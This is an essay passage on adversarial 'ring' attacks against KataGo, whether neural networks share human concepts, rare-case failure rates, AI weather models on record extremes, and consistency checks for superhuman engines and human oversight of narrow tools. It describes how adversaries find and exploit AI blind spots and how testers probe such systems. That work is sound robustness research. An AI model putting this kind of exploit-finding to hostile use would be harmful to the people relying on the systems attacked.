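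Others argue that ignoring rare traps is sensible. Responding to the earlier attack that got KataGo to pass too soon, one commenter described a road covered with lifelike models of children, where one in a thousand of the figures is a real child. A tired driver might eventually hit the child. Driving schools could train people for this road, but the training would take attention away from more common dangers or make everyone drive too slowly. Similarly, a network that used its capacity on bizarre positions might play worse in normal ones.

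The comparison fits the passing attack, because even a modest search reveals that passing loses. An alert driver would similarly stop to check. It fits rings less well, since KataGo can search for an hour and still lose the group. Learning a fully general concept may well weaken ordinary play, and this could be one reason why the network that trained for nine rounds against ring adversaries came out weaker in normal games. But if this defense succeeds, it explains why the network didn't learn the concept, and gives no reason to think that KataGo has it.

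Anyone who offers any of these defenses also has to explain why the remedy is so easy to teach. A novice who knows the basic rules only needs to be told to count a ring's liberties like any other group's, and to defend the ring if they are going to lose the race. This instruction covers rings of every size, with living or dead stones inside. The novice may still miscount a difficult race but won't need a separate lesson for each kind of ring.

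The comparison isn't entirely fair, because KataGo can't take advice in words. But a sentence can teach a novice so much only because the novice already has a concept of liberties that applies to rings and just needs to be shown where to use it. If KataGo's network had such a concept, examples of a few kinds of ring should have a similar effect, but it seems to need examples of nearly every kind.

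### Do good learners arrive at the same concepts?

The ring attack also set off a dispute about concepts in general. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, some ways of dividing up the world are so useful that very different learners will discover them. People and machines might both form the concept "tree", for example, because no slightly different category works as well. If the hypothesis is true, an advanced program should share many of our concepts without being taught them.

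Go looks like an easy case for the hypothesis because the game has few concepts and liberties follow directly from its rules. A post explaining the ring attack therefore cited KataGo's failure as evidence against the hypothesis. One commenter went further, replying that KataGo seems to have learned something that matches liberties almost everywhere but isn't the same concept. According to the hypothesis, learners should arrive at the natural concept rather than a close approximation of it.

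Wu answered that two simple concepts were available. Counting each liberty once is mathematically more elegant, but the method that goes wrong on rings is easier to compute. Ordinary games barely distinguish the two, so a small difference in how easily the network learns each one can determine which it adopts. If Wu is right, KataGo's failure shows what happens when the data don't distinguish two concepts, but it is little evidence of what would happen with data that did.

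Another participant thought the attack counted in favor of the hypothesis, because humans can describe the adversary's method in terms of living groups and races to capture even though it learned from scratch. It could instead have won through a series of slightly odd moves in which nobody could find a plan. This is a reasonable point about the adversary, but it doesn't show that KataGo understands these concepts. Humans could describe the attack in the same terms even if KataGo had misunderstood them.

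The dispute conflates the claim that learners converge with the claim that they converge on the human concept. The Go engines are fairly good evidence for convergence, because networks from separate projects, including one based on a transformer, misjudge the same kind of group, though their similar training may be the reason. They did not converge on the concept humans use, at least for rings. In chess, AlphaZero's network arrived at roughly the conventional piece values without being given them, so the outcome may depend on how often a slightly wrong concept hurts play in ordinary games. Overrating knights would hurt a chess engine's play constantly, whereas miscounting the liberties of rings almost never affects a Go engine's results.

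### Where the positions make different predictions

If ratings are a good guide to understanding, a stronger engine should lose fewer rings even without training on them. KataGo's history is some evidence against this view, because the weakness persisted through years of rising strength. A cleaner test would use a much stronger network trained only on ordinary self-play.

If the failure is only one of performance, the right judgment should appear without any new examples. Researchers did something similar in chess, where a small change to the activations of Leela's network brought back most of the solutions it had dropped. Doing the same for many kinds of rings would be strong evidence that KataGo's network had the concept all along. No such change should work across all of them if the concept is missing.

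A network with Potemkin understanding should have trouble with whatever its training left out. A researcher could train a network on every kind of ring except those with a ko fight inside, then test it on only those. A network that had acquired the general concept would handle most of the simple cases immediately. If understanding comes in degrees, performance on the missing kind should instead rise a little with each new kind added to the training, without a sudden jump.

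Block's position differs from the others only for an engine that no longer loses rings. If no adversary could find a failure, however long it trained, a behaviorist would have no further questions, but Block would still want to know how the engine avoided losing them. An engine that counted liberties correctly and one that had stored a response to every ring might play exactly the same moves, but on his view only the first could be a candidate for understanding.

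If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks with different designs should all learn the correct way of counting, given enough rings to distinguish it from the other. If they instead learn different partial fixes, an adversary trained against one network should have much less success against the others than the original ring attack did when people carried it out by hand.

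## What the failures mean for trusting specialist systems

A user who only wants good moves may not care whether KataGo understands Go. What matters then is how often it fails, and that depends on the positions it meets. Suppose the cases a system meets fall into several kinds. If kind k makes up a share wₖ of the cases, and the system fails on a share fₖ of that kind, then

failure rate in use = Σ wₖ · fₖ

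A test measures this sum for one particular mix of cases. Take a system that fails on 97 percent of cases of one rare kind, about as often as KataGo lost to its adversary, and on 1 percent of everything else:

| Share of cases that are of the rare kind | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 10.6% |
| All | 97% |

If the rare kind of case makes up 0.1 percent of the test set, it adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the test error. Halving the error on ordinary cases would improve the test score five times as much as fixing the rare kind completely.

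A test with no failures has the same limitation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, but only for cases drawn the same way as the trials. If the rare kind makes up 0.1 percent of those cases, about three of the 3,000 trials will involve it. From three successes, the tester can say with the same confidence only that the failure rate on that kind is below about 63 percent.

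Thirty successful trials on only the rare kind of case would lower this limit on the failure rate to about 10 percent. But the tester has to know that this kind of case exists, and people had used KataGo for years before the ring attack became known.

### Opponents, nature and optimizers

An opponent who looks for failures can change which cases a system faces, as the ring adversary and Kellin Pelrine did against KataGo. A good record in ordinary games then offers little protection. The main protection is the effort needed to find a weakness, and most of that effort is no longer needed once someone publishes the method.

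A deliberate search can also expose weaknesses in specialist systems outside games. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested a model trained to predict whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. When they paraphrased a randomly chosen fact of a case without changing its meaning, the prediction seldom changed. Paraphrasing the fact to which the model gave the most weight reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

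*Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of its attempts to defend KataGo, suggests that robustness will be even harder to achieve in more complicated real-world settings. This worry is reasonable wherever attackers can study a fixed system and try again as often as they like, but it applies less directly to systems that have no opponent.

A storm is no more likely to form because a forecasting model would miss it, so a model's good record on past weather is good evidence that it will forecast future weather well, as long as the mix of cases stays roughly the same. That mix can shift, for example when a warming climate brings more record heat.

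Optimization tends to expose a network's weaknesses even when nobody is looking for them. Suppose an engineer uses a network to pick the strongest of 10,000 possible alloys. The network is right about 9,990 of them and rates none of these above 90 out of 100, but it rates ten weak alloys at 95 or more. A randomly chosen alloy has only a one in a thousand chance of being seriously misrated, but the top-rated alloy is certain to be, because the engineer is selecting for high ratings and the ten misrated alloys have the highest.

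KataGo's search is also an optimizer, since it looks for the move with the best estimated result. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) describes an endgame position with four winning moves in which more search led to a worse choice. KataGo began choosing one of the winning moves at about 1,600 visits, but as it searched deeper, its estimate for that move fell and it switched to a losing one.

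Husna and Müller report that KataGo couldn't distinguish the winning moves from the losing ones, and that its estimates for the losing moves stayed high throughout. They don't describe this as a problem of optimization, but optimization becomes risky when ratings poorly predict which moves win, because the highest-rated move may be the most overrated one. We can't tell from one position how often this happens, and more search generally helps KataGo.

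### Weather outside the training data

Physics-based weather models calculate the weather from equations that describe the atmosphere. AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather. They are often more accurate on average than physics-based models, and they use a fraction of the computing power. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models are also more accurate when the weather is more extreme than any on record.

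The researchers identified every case in 2020 where the temperature or wind speed at a point on land broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heat wave can break records at many neighboring points. They compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, a high-resolution physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

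Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES over the whole year, but HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking weather at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). The pattern was the same in 2018. The AI models' forecasts were generally too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data.

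Two replies from 2026 question that conclusion. One problem is that the test included only days when a record fell, so someone who forecast a record every day would look excellent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and HRES also did better in additional tests that accounted for false alarms.

The AI models in the study also aim at a different target. Training a network to minimize its squared error teaches it to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of 34°C and a 20 percent chance of 40°C, and the record is 38°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is

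0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 40 = 35.2°C

A network can therefore estimate the probabilities exactly right and still not forecast a record. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, so its forecast will sometimes reach 40 degrees.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, show how much the choice of measure matters. Zhang, who led the original study, is a co-author. They compared HRES with three AI models on records set in 2022, and their percentages imply these numbers for every 1,000 heat records:

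| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES catches the most records but raises almost nine times as many false alarms as Aurora. It generally ranks first on a measure that covers only the observed records, but at longer lead times it ranks behind all the AI models on a measure that penalizes false alarms heavily. Based on the figures in the table, HRES is a better choice than Aurora if missing a record is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A city deciding whether to open cooling centers may well consider a missed record that much worse.

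*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mismatch between targets by comparing probabilities. The European Centre runs its physics-based model 50 times, and the share of runs that exceed a record is the forecast probability of breaking it. Two newer AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, also produce sets of possible outcomes. The researchers scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 30 percent scores 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it doesn't.

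In three-day forecasts of record heat in 2022, the AI models' average scores were 21 and 24 percent better than the physics-based runs' scores. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the records were hotter than all 50 physics-based runs, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the AI models. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based share to 9 to 16 percent, but the corrected forecasts still scored worse than the AI models.

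These results cover only one year and one variable, and they depend partly on what counts as a record. Two widely used estimates of the weather in 2022 contain 622,799 and 795,818 cases of record heat, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. When scored against the other estimate, the AI models lost most of their advantage, and at some lead times the physics-based runs did better on records. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models did better again, by 7 and 10 percent three days ahead. Record heat is therefore no longer a clear example of AI models failing where physics-based ones succeed, though Wessel and colleagues don't rule out that the AI models have trouble extrapolating.

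*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment that gives better evidence of that. The researchers trained several copies of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on weather from 1979 to 2015. One copy learned from all the data. The others learned from data without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, either worldwide or in a single ocean basin. The researchers then tested every copy on Category 5 storms, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

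All the copies forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without any strong cyclones couldn't accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. As with KataGo's problem with rings, the failure didn't show up in the average measure. However, Sun and colleagues found that the model showed promise in learning from strong storms in one region and forecasting them in another.

This may also explain why GraphCast did well on Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024, the subject of *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. Zhang and colleagues mention the case as a sign that AI models may cope with an event new to a region if it resembles past extremes elsewhere.

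When the training data do include strong storms, specialist models can forecast cyclones very well. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained partly on a worldwide database of past storms. On cyclones from 2023 to 2025, it was ahead of leading operational models by at least a day on average, so its four-day forecast would be about as good as another model's three-day forecast. These are the developers' own results, but *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) also reports good results for other AI models on 178 cyclones. The two operational AI models it covers outperformed the physics-based runs by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole.

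### Checking a system that is stronger than its testers

Nobody can look up the true value of most chess or Go positions, so Fluri and colleagues propose checking whether a system's answers are consistent with one another. If inputs are related in a known way, their true values must be related too, even if those values are unknown.

One of their checks uses chess positions without pawns or castling. Pawns are the only pieces whose moves depend on which way the board faces, so rotating such a position 90 degrees doesn't change who is winning. The researchers generated 200,000 of these positions, rotated or mirrored each one in several ways, and had Leela Chess Zero evaluate every version with 400 visits, enough for superhuman play.

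Suppose Leela, which rates positions from −1 to 1, gives a position 0.6 and the rotated version 0. Both have the same true value, v, so

|0.6 − v| + |0 − v| ≥ 0.6

At least one of the two evaluations must therefore be off by 0.3 or more. A tester doesn't need to play chess well to establish this, but the check doesn't show which evaluation is wrong.

The largest difference between versions of the same position was more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of the positions, more than 0.25 in 0.6 percent, and more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent, or about 180 positions. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

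Another check compares the evaluation before and after the engine's own recommended move. If the move is best, playing it shouldn't change the expected result much. The evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in 0.03 percent of 400,000 positions from a game database. In one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. The move was a blunder that let White force checkmate, and after it was played, Leela's estimate fell to 0.

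These checks miss consistent errors. If KataGo rates a doomed ring as safe in every orientation, rotating the board won't reveal the mistake. Comparing KataGo's evaluations along its recommended line would work better, because its estimate eventually drops sharply. But testers would have to follow the line to the capture and start from positions that contain an endangered ring, which are rare in random samples.

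Some inconsistencies also matter less in practice than they first appear to. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar tests of Stockfish. One team found inconsistencies in a set of more than 40,000 positions. Another reproduced them with the same shallow search, but found the engine much more consistent with deeper searches and positions from real games. Fluri and colleagues' rotation test also used artificial positions. They had no pawns, which is rare in master games, so the test's failure rate is probably a poor guide to how often Leela errs in play.

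Improving one kind of consistency may not improve others. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, a 2023 language model, for probabilities of future events. When they told it to consider each question together with its opposite, the share of serious contradictions between answers fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but serious disagreements between differently worded versions of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. This is one experiment with an old model, but the result resembles what happened when KataGo was trained on rings. It learned to resist the familiar attacks but remained vulnerable to new ones.

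Some Go endgames have exact answers. When safe stones divide the board into separate small areas, a conventional program can solve each area and combine the results to find perfect moves. Husna and Müller compared KataGo with a solver of this kind. They started with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go, in which White can win by half a point, and used the solver to create easier positions as well. The table shows how often a strong KataGo network found a correct move:

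| Positions | Number | Network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Same problems with clearer boundaries | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect play | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Reduced versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The easier positions usually have several winning moves, while the original problems have only one or two. Across all 541 positions, KataGo finds a correct move 97.4 percent of the time with 100 visits, but it misses about a quarter of the original problems. A single score again depends mostly on the mix of easier and original positions.

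The success rate on the hard problems rose at first as Husna and Müller increased the search, then started to decline before 102,400 visits. In matches against the solver from the positions of perfect play, KataGo with 500 visits kept a winning position in 90.8 percent of games. It had particular trouble with long corridors of nearly equal value, and often played a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move.

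A solver can catch a consistent error, which the other checks can't, but only in positions that it can solve. In these endgames, the large groups are already safe and only small areas are undecided. A ring attack threatens a large group, so KataGo could find every correct move in this study and still lose a large group to a ring attack in its next game. Most specialist systems also work in fields where no exact solver exists.

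### The argument for narrow tools

Many advocates of specialist systems accept that the systems will make mistakes. The engineer Eric Drexler and the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who made his case in 2025, both favor tools that do a limited job and produce results people can check. Limiting the job limits the damage. KataGo can only return moves and evaluations, so its worst failure loses someone a game or misleads a student.

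A system with a narrow task can still face a huge range of inputs. Go has one task and a few simple rules, yet testers can examine only a tiny fraction of its positions. Keeping a system's task narrow limits what its errors can affect much more reliably than it prevents them.

The argument for narrow tools therefore relies heavily on human checking. An amateur can catch KataGo's mistake with a ring of stones because counting liberties takes much less skill than playing at KataGo's level. The same amateur could not catch a half-point error in one of Husna and Müller's endgames, or judge which of two good opening moves is better. Human checking works best when an error leaves a simple sign, somebody is looking for it, and there is time to correct it before it does damage.

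Someone who sees the error may still be unable to persuade anyone else. Suppose an engine makes a serious mistake on one move in a thousand, always involving a ring. An amateur objects to 90 percent of the mistakes, but also to 5 percent of the good moves because they look strange. Over 100,000 moves, the amateur raises 90 correct objections and 4,995 mistaken ones, so fewer than one objection in 50 is right.

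Anyone who kept track of who was right would soon learn to side with the engine. This would be sensible in almost every case, but none of the 100 mistakes would be caught. KataGo's misplaced confidence in these positions makes deference more tempting. A student who is worried about a group but sees that KataGo expects to win will probably dismiss the worry as a beginner's error.

A narrower check would deserve more trust. If the amateur objected only when a large ring was short of liberties and had no clear way to live, 90 out of 100 objections might be correct, even though the amateur's general judgment was no better. Once people know about a weakness, they can write a rule like this and decide in advance that it overrides the engine's record. Such a rule wouldn't help with a weakness that nobody has found yet.

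Another computer system can check a specialist system if the two fail in different ways. Leela Zero would be a poor check on KataGo's judgment of rings because it misjudges them too. AI weather models may have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that these models tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events, and they recommend running AI and physics-based forecasts side by side. Combining forecasts can also improve ordinary accuracy, as happened when WeatherNext Cyclones' developers added it to a weighted average of several models.
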